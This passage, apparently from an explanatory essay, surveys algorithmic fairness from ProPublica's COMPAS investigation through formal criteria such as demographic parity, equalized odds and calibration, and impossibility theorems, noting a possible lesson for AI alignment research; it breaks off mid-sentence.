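# Algorithmic fairness from formal metrics to sociotechnical critique, and what that history means for AI alignment

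## The COMPAS dispute and the formal definitions of fairness

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research, mostly within computer science and statistics, on whether decisions based on statistical predictions treat people fairly, and on how to build prediction tools that do. Courts use such predictions to decide whom to release before trial, banks to decide who gets a loan, and employers to choose whom to interview. The questions are older than the field. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021) note in *Algorithmic Fairness* that psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s. In the 2010s a much larger group of researchers began to define fairness as a mathematical condition that an auditor could check against data or an engineer could build into a model, and a case raised by journalists made those conditions famous.

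### ProPublica's investigation and the vendor's reply

In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit American news organisation, published a story on COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica compared two petty theft arrests. Brisha Borden, who is Black and had four juvenile misdemeanours on her record, was arrested after she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter. COMPAS gave her a score of 8 out of 10. It gave a 3 to Vernon Prater, who is white and whose record included two armed robberies and an attempted armed robbery. Borden did not reoffend, while Prater later committed grand theft.

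Two cases are little evidence about a tool that scores thousands of people. ProPublica made its statistical argument in a companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people scored by the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 scored before trial, since the county used the tool mainly to decide on pretrial release, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. (A check of 400 random cases found wrong matches in about 4%.) They calculated error rates from the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and the reporters pooled medium and high as "higher risk". Throughout this dispute, "reoffended" means that police arrested the person again. The reporters counted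 new arrests within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates.

COMPAS had rated 44.85% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk (805 of 1,795), compared with 23.45% of white defendants who did not reoffend (349 of 1,488). Among defendants who did reoffend, 47.72% of white defendants had low scores, compared with 27.99% of Black defendants. When the reporters counted only high scores, the gap among non-reoffenders remained, with 16% of Black defendants and 5% of white defendants rated high risk.

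The vendor, Northpointe (now Equivant), re-analysed the data and, in its *Response to ProPublica*, rejected the finding of racial bias. It argued that COMPAS ratings predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups, and ProPublica's own tables support this. Among defendants with a higher-risk rating, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a judge could interpret the rating in much the same way for both groups. Northpointe attributed the difference in error rates to the groups' different distributions of scores.

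ProPublica conceded that arithmetic but denied that it settled anything. The reporters wrote that Northpointe was looking at the tool from the judge's side, and that things looked very different to a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal. The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly told them that a score could be unbiased for the sentencer and biased for the defendant. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters also denied having ignored the higher rate of reoffending among Black defendants, citing a statistical model that held constant age, sex, prior crimes and whether the person later reoffended. In that model, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. This rebuttal is weaker than it looks, because holding later reoffending constant assumes that people with the same outcome should get the same score, which Northpointe disputed.

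Both sets of figures are right. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) examined the records of 6,150 Black and white defendants. She found that defendants with the same COMPAS score reoffended at roughly the same rate in both groups, and that ratings above a cutoff predicted reoffending equally well for both when the cutoff was 4 or higher. But error rates differed by race across the range of cutoffs. Corbett-Davies and co-authors (2016) wrote in the *Washington Post* that the core of the disagreement was an ethical question about what it means for an algorithm to be fair.

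### The vocabulary of errors

Suppose a tool assesses 100 people in each of two groups and flags some of them as high risk. Each person then falls into one of four cells in a table called a confusion matrix, depending on whether the tool flagged them and whether they reoffended.

| | Flagged and reoffended (true positive) | Flagged, did not reoffend (false positive) | Not flagged but reoffended (false negative) | Not flagged, did not reoffend (true negative) |
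|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Group B | 16 | 4 | 4 | 76 |

The base rate is the share of a group that reoffends, which is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags, which is 10 out of 50 (20%) in group A and 4 out of 80 (5%) in group B. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, which is 10 out of 50 in group A and 4 out of 20 in group B, or 20% in both. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who reoffend, which is 40 out of 50 in group A and 16 out of 20 in group B, or 80% in both.

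The COMPAS dispute has the same structure as this example. A critic can object that an innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of the other group, and the vendor can reply that 80% of flags are correct in both groups.

The denominators are easy to mix up, and ProPublica did so at one point in its reply to the company. It gave 45% and 23% as the shares of *higher-risk* Black and white defendants whom the tool had misclassified. Those numbers are false positive rates, which are shares of the defendants in each group who did not reoffend. Among defendants rated higher-risk, the tool misclassified 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants, so the rate is higher for white defendants by this measure.

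### Criteria that compare groups

The simplest approach is to leave the protected attribute, such as race, out of the model. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, and few of them defend it, because other features (a postcode, a first language) often reveal the attribute. Most formal criteria instead concern the model's outputs. In the notation of Mitchell and colleagues, A is a person's group, Y the true outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not), S the score and D the decision. P(D = 1 | A = a) is the probability of a positive decision among members of group a.

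Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal rates of positive decisions:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

The moral idea behind this criterion is that benefits and burdens should reach groups in equal proportion, whatever their records show. This is most persuasive to someone who thinks the records mismeasure one group, or that they are accurate but reflect an injustice. Chouldechova finds the criterion well suited to hiring and admissions, where a law may call for proportional selection, but hard to justify for predicting crime. The tool in the invented table fails the criterion because it flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

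Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed an alternative after finding two faults with demographic parity. Picture a lender with good data on one group and almost none on the other. It can pick out the creditworthy applicants in the first group, choose more or less at random in the second, match the percentages, and pass. And if default rates really do differ between groups, a lender who could foresee every default perfectly would fail. Their criterion, equalized odds, compares only people with the same true outcome:

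P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

When y = 0, this condition makes the false positive rates equal across groups, and when y = 1, it makes the false negative rates equal. The perfect forecaster satisfies it, but the careless lender does not. The moral idea is that people who are alike in the relevant respect should run the same risk of a mistake, and ProPublica's complaint on behalf of defendants was that they did not. A looser version, equal opportunity, applies only when y = 1, where 1 stands for the good outcome. In lending, it requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group.

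Hardt and colleagues tested these criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They imagined a lender who makes money only on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and compared the profit under each criterion with what the lender could earn by setting a different cutoff for each race. A single cutoff for all races earned 99.3% of that profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Under the single cutoff, among applicants who would not have defaulted, Black applicants had a much harder time getting loans than others. Demographic parity reversed the disadvantage. Equalized odds reduced profit so much because the scores were less accurate for minorities, and a lender who must match error rates has to be as inaccurate for every group as it is for the group whose defaults it predicts worst.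 Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage of the criterion, because it moves the burden of poor prediction from the applicants to the lender, who can pay for better data. The percentages depend on one data set and one assumed profit margin, but the example shows that the choice of criterion affects who gets a loan.

Northpointe's defence rests on predictive parity, which turns the condition around and starts from the decision:

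P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b)

Predictive parity requires the positive predictive value to be the same in every group. The rationale is that a flag should be equally strong evidence about anyone who receives it, so that nobody acting on flags has reason to discount them for one group. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as the decision-maker's viewpoint. Its defenders argue that groups should be compared among people with the same prediction, because a judge knows the prediction but cannot know the outcome. In the invented table, predictive parity holds (80% in both groups) but equalized odds does not, because the false positive rates differ. A worse tool for group B could flag the same 16 reoffenders and also 16 of the 80 people who do not reoffend. Both groups would then have false positive and false negative rates of 20%, so equalized odds would hold, but only half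 the flags in group B would be correct. When base rates differ, no tool can satisfy both criteria outside special cases.

Calibration within groups applies to scores and not to yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, treat a score as an estimated probability and require that it be accurate in each group separately:

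P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

In any group, 70% of the people who get a score of 0.7 should have the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if this fails, whoever uses the scores has an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. Chouldechova uses a weaker form, in which people with the same score must have the outcome at the same rate in both groups, but that rate need not equal the score. This form suits COMPAS because its scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities.

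People in the COMPAS debate often confused calibration with predictive parity. In the invented table, 10 of the 50 people the tool did not flag in group A reoffended (20%), compared with 4 of the 80 in group B (5%). "Low risk" therefore means a different risk in each group, so calibration fails even in its weaker form, though predictive parity holds. Calibration can also hold without predictive parity. If the cutoff is 0.5 and everyone above it scores 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, the scores can be perfectly calibrated even though a flag is right 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second.

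Kleinberg and colleagues also carried the error-rate idea over to scores. *Balance for the positive class* requires that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group, and *balance for the negative class* requires the same for people who do not have it:

E(S | Y = 1, A = a) = E(S | Y = 1, A = b), and E(S | Y = 0, A = a) = E(S | Y = 0, A = b)

where E stands for the average. On their reading, ProPublica had shown that COMPAS violates the two balance conditions, and its defenders had shown that it satisfies calibration.

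These formulas reflect an old disagreement in political philosophy. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) quotes the economist Calsamiglia's definition of equality of opportunity, which holds that a person's well-being should not depend on irrelevant characteristics. Philosophers differ mainly over which characteristics are irrelevant. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) shows that demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity can all be written as special cases of equality of opportunity as economists model it. Someone who prefers demographic parity to equalized odds is in effect denying that the recorded outcome is a good enough reason to treat groups differently, so more data on defaults or arrests would not change their mind.

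### Criteria that compare individuals

All the group criteria use only the joint statistics of outcome, group and score (or decision), and ignore what the features mean. Hardt and colleagues demonstrated this limitation in their own criteria by constructing two imaginary lending scenarios. In one, the most accurate score uses something like the language spoken at home, which reveals a person's group but nothing further about repayment. In the other, it uses income, which bears directly on repayment and happens to differ between groups. The first looks like profiling and the second much less so. Yet both scenarios produce exactly the same joint statistics, so no test of this kind can tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires information from outside the data.

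Dwork and colleagues had already proposed one candidate, a measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand. Their classifier M gives each person x a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes, M(x), and d(x, y) is the distance between persons x and y. Individual fairness is the condition that

distance between M(x) and M(y) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of people x and y

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If a bank either grants or refuses a loan, and distances run from 0 to 1, the chances of approval for two applicants at distance 0.1 can differ by at most ten percentage points. The moral idea is that like cases deserve like treatment. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects this idea with Aristotle's "justice as consistency".

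Dwork and colleagues arrived at individual fairness through cases in which demographic parity holds but individuals still fare badly. A firm might interview the right number of minority candidates but pick unqualified ones, then cite their failure as a reason to hire none. An advertiser might show an offer to equal shares of two groups but choose people likely to want it in one group and people unlikely to want it in the other. If the measure of similarity reflects qualifications or interest, both schemes treat similar people differently, which individual fairness forbids.

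Individual fairness does not guarantee equal treatment of groups, however. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the population and nearly all of its members have low credit scores. A bank may show the better loan offer to people with high scores and the worse one to everybody else. Similar people get similar offers, but the minority hardly ever sees the better one. Dwork and colleagues worked out how large a gap between two groups' rates individual fairness can allow. For distances between 0 and 1, the largest gap equals the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move, in the space of similarities, to be distributed like the other group. If the groups are close together, individual fairness also ensures demographic parity, or nearly so.

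The framework therefore depends on the metric d. Dwork and colleagues wanted a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose d publicly and leave it open to revision. They admitted that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available was one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, brought in a causal model instead. Such a model lists a person's observed features X, the unobserved background factors U, and equations for how each feature arises from the others. Write D(a′) for the decision a person would have received had their group been a′, with everything that group membership causes changing accordingly. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x in group a, and every other group a′,

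P(D(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(D(a′) = y | X = x, A = a), for every possible decision y

To calculate this, the analyst infers the person's background factors from what is known about them, changes the group in the equations, and works out the resulting decision. The moral idea is close to the everyday complaint "this would not have happened to me if I were white". A predictor is automatically counterfactually fair if it uses only things that group membership does not cause.

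In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also like red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour overcharges members of that race, even though its formula doesn't include race. If the insurer adds race to a simple linear model, the model subtracts the part of the preference for red that comes from race. This leaves an estimate of aggressiveness, and the price becomes counterfactually fair.

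The red car example also shows how counterfactual fairness differs from individual fairness. Suppose two drivers of different races have identical red cars and identical records. If the similarity metric considers only cars and records, the distance between the drivers is zero, and individual fairness requires the same premium for both. But a premium that depends on the car alone is not counterfactually fair, because a red car is weaker evidence of aggressive driving where red cars are common for other reasons. Dwork and colleagues could reply that a good metric would allow for this. The dispute would then be about who chooses the metric, much as the dispute over counterfactual fairness becomes one about who draws the causal model.

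Researchers dispute whether the causal apparatus adds anything in practice. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. In Rosenblatt's experiments on several data sets, two simple benchmark methods beat three existing counterfactual fairness algorithms on fairness, accuracy and efficiency. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects the equivalence. Silva has a stake in the criterion because he helped propose it, but his main point is hard to refute. Causal models that fit the same data equally well can imply different answers about which predictors are counterfactually fair. For any predictor that satisfies demographic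 parity and ignores causal assumptions, one can construct a world that explains the data but in which the predictor is unfair to individuals. The two definitions are therefore distinct, but Rosenblatt's experiments still suggest that practitioners may gain little from using the harder method instead of a simpler one.

### From a workshop to a field

The people working on these definitions first met regularly at an annual workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised the first one in December 2014, alongside NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences. ProPublica's story then brought in many more people, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits it with helping to propel research on algorithmic fairness. In February 2018 a stand-alone Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency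 opened at New York University, and lawyers and social scientists took part as well as computer scientists. The Association for Computing Machinery took it on the following year. The conference has been called FAccT since 2021, and much of the later criticism of formal criteria appeared in its proceedings.

Some of that criticism started from points made in the founding papers. Hardt and colleagues warned that meeting their condition did not prove fairness, and that resolving a concern about fairness would always take substantial investigation of the particular domain. Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and noted that the harm a score does depends on how and where people use it. Later critics centred their work on her second point. They studied the sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, rules and organisations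 that determine its effects.

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as intended, or according to chosen values. One strand of alignment research also starts from mathematics. Researchers model an agent that chooses actions to achieve goals, and prove what it will or cannot do. Fairness researchers began with formal definitions, proved that the definitions conflict, and then turned, at least in part, to studying institutions. That history could be a precedent for the formal strand of alignment research, a warning to it, or a poor guide because the two problems differ too much.

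## Why common fairness criteria cannot all hold at once

In 2016 and 2017, several researchers independently proved that, outside a few special cases, no tool can satisfy both sides' criteria in the COMPAS dispute by making its flags equally reliable for each group and its error rates equal across groups. The finding was partly a rediscovery. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace it to the 1960s and 1970s, when specialists in school and job testing put forward competing fairness criteria and found that no single test could meet all of them.

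### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova proved the conflict for yes-or-no decisions with a few lines of algebra on the confusion matrix. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Write TP and FP for the numbers of true and false positives, FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. The group contains pN people who have the outcome, and the tool flags all of them except the share it misses:

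TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

The positive predictive value is TP/(TP + FP). Solving for FP gives

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome. After substitution N cancels, which leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any tool and any group. The first factor is the odds of the outcome in the group. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the other two factors are the same for both, so their false positive rates differ in the same proportion as their odds.

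Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, it flags 70% of the people who have the outcome, and 70% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B after raising its false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 140 | 140 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 60 | 240 |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 70% | 37% |
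| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% | 30% |

If 70% of flags are correct in both groups, group A has 350 correct flags and 150 wrong ones. Those 150 people are 30% of the 500 in group A who do not have the outcome. Group B has 140 correct flags and 60 wrong ones, and those 60 people are 7.5% of the 800 who do not have the outcome. The odds of having the outcome are four times as high in group A (1 versus 0.25), and so is the false positive rate.

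An engineer told to equalise the error rates could flag another 180 people in group B who do not have the outcome. This would raise group B's false positive rate to 30%, but only 140 of its 380 flags, or about 37%, would then be correct. Nobody in group A would be better off, and anyone acting on the flags would have good reason to trust those for group B less.

The engineer could instead keep 70% of flags correct in both groups and equalise the false positive rates by letting the false negative rates differ. Group B's false positive rate cannot rise to group A's 30%. Even if the tool caught all 200 people in group B who have the outcome, it could wrongly flag only about 86 of the other 800, or 10.7%, before fewer than 70% of its flags were correct. Group A's rate must therefore fall. At 7.5%, the tool could make about 38 wrong flags in group A and only about 88 correct ones, so it would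 miss more than 80% of the people in that group who have the outcome. In the Broward County data, Chouldechova found that matching the false positive rates in this way would push the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%. She thought that giving up equal predictive values might be better, at least in some cases.

Her reason was the effect of errors on sentences. Suppose a court gives the maximum penalty to everyone with a high-risk rating and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is then

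(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates)

If the minimum penalty is no jail, someone who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to go to jail in group A as in group B. This argument applies only when being flagged as high risk leads to a penalty. Some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help, and a false positive may benefit the person in those cases.

The identity also gives an estimate of how much of the COMPAS gap came from base rates. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the odds of reoffending were about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. If predictive values and false negative rates had been equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would also have been about 1.6 times as high. ProPublica measured a ratio of 1.9. The extra disparity arose because COMPAS, at ProPublica's cutoff, flagged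 a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did, a difference that unequal base rates do not make unavoidable.

Predictive parity and equalized odds can both hold without perfect prediction in one case, when every flag is correct. PPV is then 1, so the middle factor is zero and so is the false positive rate in both groups, whatever their base rates. The tool could still miss 30% of the people with the outcome in each group. Calibration would then fail, even in its weaker form, because 23% of the people without flags in group A would have the outcome, compared with 7% in group B.

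### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues started from calibration, which closes this loophole. They proved that a score can be calibrated within each group and satisfy balance for both the positive and negative classes only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

The first step of the proof is that, under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate p. If 100 people in a group have a score of 0.7, their scores add up to 70, and by calibration 70 of them have the outcome. These two numbers also match at every other score, so the group's total score equals the number of people in it who have the outcome. Dividing both totals by the size of the group gives the average score and the base rate.

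Now let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of people who do not. The first kind of person makes up a share p of the group, so

py + (1 − p)x = p

which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and the same x and y can satisfy both equations only if y = 1, which makes x = 0. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone with the outcome must have a score of 1 and everyone without it a score of 0.

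With base rates of 50% and 20%, if people with the outcome average a score of 0.7, the others must average 0.3 in group A and 0.075 in group B. These averages match the false positive rates in the table because the tool there flags 500 people in group A and 200 in group B, exactly as many as have the outcome. If a flag counts as a score of 1, each group's total score again equals the number of people in it with the outcome.

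Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that the true probability of the outcome is known for every combination of features, and they allowed people with identical features to receive different scores at random. The fairness criteria conflict even under these favorable assumptions, so more data or a better training method can't remove the conflict unless the features are enough to determine the outcome. Real tools are far from perfect prediction. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, cites Northpointe's own figure for COMPAS, an AUC of about 0.7. The AUC is a standard measure of ranking accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

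Even equal base rates do not guarantee a useful solution. Giving everyone the base rate as their score satisfies all three conditions but does not distinguish between people. More informative scores may also satisfy them, but if the most accurate calibrated score is unbalanced, any score that meets all three conditions must be less accurate.

Northpointe used predictive parity to defend COMPAS. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) shows that applying a cutoff to scores generally breaks predictive parity, even when the scores equal the true probabilities.

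Demographic parity makes matters worse. Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration (in its weaker form). The conflict between calibration within groups and demographic parity is immediate, because calibrated scores average 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. For demographic parity and equalized odds, write the share of a group that the tool flags as

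p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR

If two groups have different base rates but the same false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR), the tool can flag an equal share of each group only when 1 − FNR = FPR. It would then flag people with the outcome as often as people without it.

### Near misses

Nobody running a court or a bank needs exact equality, so it matters whether the criteria can hold approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a version of their theorem for this case. Suppose each of the three conditions may be off by a proportion ε. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

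f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

With a tolerance of 1%, f is about 0.105. Groups whose base rates are more than 10.5 percentage points apart would therefore need nearly perfect prediction, with an average score of at least 0.895 for people who have the outcome. With a tolerance of 5%, f is about 0.32, and the theorem rules out nothing for groups A and B, whose base rates are 30 points apart. The theorem is strong only for tolerances much smaller than those a regulator might accept, which is one reason some researchers went on to study relaxed criteria.

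An exact formula came later. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. They prove that

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × [P(A = a | Y = 1) − P(A = a | Y = 0)]

Miscalibration here is the difference between the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score, and imbalance is the difference between their average scores among people with the same outcome. Both are weighted sums, with the most weight where both groups have many people. The mean squared error measures how far the scores are from the outcomes. The last term is zero when base rates are equal. If miscalibration and imbalance are both zero, one factor on the right must also be zero, which is the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

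Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. Their formula also works for yes-or-no decisions, so it applies to the table. In the original version, the total is about 0.053. Roughly two thirds of it is miscalibration, because 30% of unflagged people in group A have the outcome, compared with 7.5% in group B. The rest is the difference in false positive rates. When the engineer raises group B's false positive rate to 30%, that difference disappears, but the total rises by a fifth to about 0.064, all of it miscalibration.

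Elzayn and Goldin saw a similar pattern in experiments on COMPAS and three other standard data sets. Methods that reduced one fairness violation tended to increase another, and those that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total violation. They conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements in yes-or-no prediction, since a more accurate score leaves less unfairness to distribute. This holds for the total but not for every component. Gaps in opposite directions also cancel in the total, so a small total could hide two large violations.

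Smola and Smola give a simpler bound on how closely a tool can approach both demographic parity and equalized odds. They add the gap in the groups' flag rates to the larger of the gaps in their true positive rates (1 − FNR) and false positive rates. This sum must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the tool's predictive signal, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate in either group. In group B of the original example, the signal is 70% − 7.5%, or 62.5 points, and the base rates are 30 points apart, so the sum must be at least 18.75 points. It is actually 52.5 points, so the tool could be considerably fairer on these two measures without violating the bound.

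### What the theorems assume

The classical theorems assume that base rates differ, that prediction is imperfect, and that all the criteria must hold at once. They also take the data as given, so they rule out less than the word "impossibility" suggests.

The base rates are calculated from recorded outcomes. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI statistics she consulted, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates will differ even if the groups behave the same way. The arithmetic is the same whether a gap in the records reflects what people did or whom the police arrested, so an auditor cannot use it to determine the cause.

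The theorems also treat base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop this assumption and model people as choosing whether to comply with a rule based on how the institution will classify them and the consequences. The institution first randomises some decisions so that error rates match across groups. It then sets the stakes, such as the size of a fine, so that both groups comply at the same rate. Once base rates are equal, equalized odds and predictive parity can both hold. However, the same decision may have to carry a larger fine for one group than for the other. Penn and Patty find that equal stakes are also possible in a broad set of circumstances, but not guaranteed in general. The result also depends on people changing their actual behaviour. If they learn only to appear more compliant, base rates do not change and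 the criteria still conflict.

Another assumption is that the outcome is either yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin give a counterexample for outcomes that vary by degree. Suppose an outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone in the lower half gets a score of 0.25 while everyone in the upper half gets 0.75. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The groups' average outcomes are then 0.7 and 0.3, and the predictions are far from perfect. Yet calibration holds, because people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups, and balance holds, because people with the same outcome always get the same score. The example is contrived, and Elzayn and Goldin also identify conditions under which the conflict returns, but it shows that a proof about a yes-or-no outcome such as reoffending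 does not automatically apply to one that varies by degree, such as income.

For policy, what matters most is that the theorems rule out meeting all the criteria at once, not meeting any single one. Hardt and colleagues had already shown how to achieve equalized odds, and COMPAS itself was roughly calibrated. Some combinations are also possible. Defrance and De Bie, in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, set out to identify the largest sets of common definitions that a yes-or-no classifier can satisfy together. The theorems show that fairness itself is impossible only if we add the moral premise that each of the conflicting conditions is necessary for fairness. Someone who rejects one of those conditions on principle therefore faces no dilemma.

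The conflict remains when a judge replaces the algorithm. A judge who detains some defendants and releases others also sorts people into two classes, and Chouldechova's identity depends only on how many people fall into each cell of the confusion matrix. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) point out that their analysis of the tension between public safety and fairness criteria also applies to people who follow structured decision rules. Raghavan attributes the problem to risk prediction itself, whoever does it. Kleinberg and colleagues give a medical example. If more women than men carry a disease, any imperfect test that estimates a person's risk of being a carrier must give skewed estimates for at least one sex, different average risks to healthy men and healthy women, or different average risks to male and female carriers.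 The conflict can therefore occur without any prejudice, though its presence does not show that a particular judge or tool is free of prejudice.

### No-Free-Fairness and the Pokémon theorem

Two sets of results from 2026 concern broader limits. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) uses a single measure instead of several conflicting criteria. The measure is the average loss for everyone outside a subgroup divided by the average loss within it, where any loss can be used, such as the error rate. A ratio of 1 means parity.

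Than's first theorem assumes that even the best possible rule has some cost for the subgroup, as it will wherever outcomes are partly a matter of chance. It does not assume unequal base rates. For ratios r up to 1,

overall cost ≥ r × lowest achievable cost for the subgroup

(For larger ratios, the right-hand side is multiplied by the share of people outside the subgroup.) Suppose the subgroup is 20% of the population and no rule can get the subgroup's error rate below 10%, while a good rule makes no errors on anyone else. The lowest overall error rate is then 2%. Requiring equal error rates raises it to at least 10%, and all the additional errors fall on people outside the subgroup, without helping anyone in it.

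Than summarises the theorem by saying that any decision rule is "either bad or unfair", which is too strong. Under the inequality, parity is possible but can require a higher error rate. Sometimes it requires no increase. If the lowest achievable error rate is 10% for everyone else as well, the best rule already has a ratio of 1. The trade-off arises because one group is harder to predict than another.

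The second theorem concerns learning from a limited number of examples, a problem that Kleinberg and colleagues set aside by assuming that the scorer knows the true probabilities. For yes-or-no tasks that have a perfect rule, Than constructs a worst case by splitting the people outside the subgroup into at least twice as many cells as there are training examples and letting a coin flip decide the correct answer for each cell. The learner has seen at most half the cells and can only guess at the rest, so it errs on at least a quarter of these people on average. Than deduces that the expected ratio is at least 1/4. This bound does not exclude parity, which is a ratio of 1, so it does not prove Than's conclusion that no learning procedure can consistently avoid unequal performance. For example, a learner that ignored its data and guessed at random would err half the time in both groups.

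The claim that strict fairness may require exponentially many examples has a similar weakness. To keep the ratio from becoming very large when costs are tiny, Than sets a minimum c, between 0 and 1, for the subgroup's cost in the denominator. By a corollary, the worst-case overall cost is at least c/4 times the share of people outside the subgroup, and Than lets c shrink slowly as the sample grows. However, c is only part of the measure and does not affect what the learner does, so the inequality holds for every c at once. With c = 1, it means that however large the sample is, the overall cost stays above a fixed level on some tasks. This is a general limit on learning without assumptions about the data, and it would apply even without a fairness requirement.

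Than's third theorem restates the first inequality for a restricted class of models, using the lowest cost that any model in the class can achieve for the subgroup. A richer model may remove this limit. The first and third theorems are the useful part of the work. They apply to any non-negative cost, so they cover tasks such as ranking or text generation, where a false positive rate may not be defined. The practical remedy they suggest is to collect better features and build better models for the people whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

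Many group criteria compare the average of some quantity across groups, such as the share of people flagged. Smola and Smola's main theorem is that if the groups' features differ in distribution at all, a model that passes any finite list of such comparisons will still fail another one. For example, two groups may have the same average income but different shares of very poor people. Passing a finite list of criteria therefore does not certify that a model is fair. The result holds even when base rates are equal, and it does not depend on a clash between criteria.

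How worrying the theorem is depends on which comparison fails. The proof shows that some measurable difference between the groups must remain, but that difference may be irrelevant to any decision about them, and nobody may have reason to call it unfair. Smola and Smola recommend choosing criteria to suit the setting. They suggest that a court might prioritize matching error rates, while an employer might prioritize selecting from each group at the same rate.

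## Replies that keep formal criteria

The impossibility theorems rule out meeting every criterion exactly, and many researchers responded by changing their requirements while keeping the mathematical approach. Some settled for approximate equality. Others, many of them philosophers and legal scholars, argued that only some of the criteria are relevant to fairness. Others extended the models to include things the early criteria had left out, such as small subgroups and the later effects of a decision.

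### Accepting approximate equality

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, suggest that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the setting, and ask how often the criteria are then compatible. For false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy, they derive a formula. If two groups' base rates are g apart and each measure may differ by up to t, the three conditions can hold together for this share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates:

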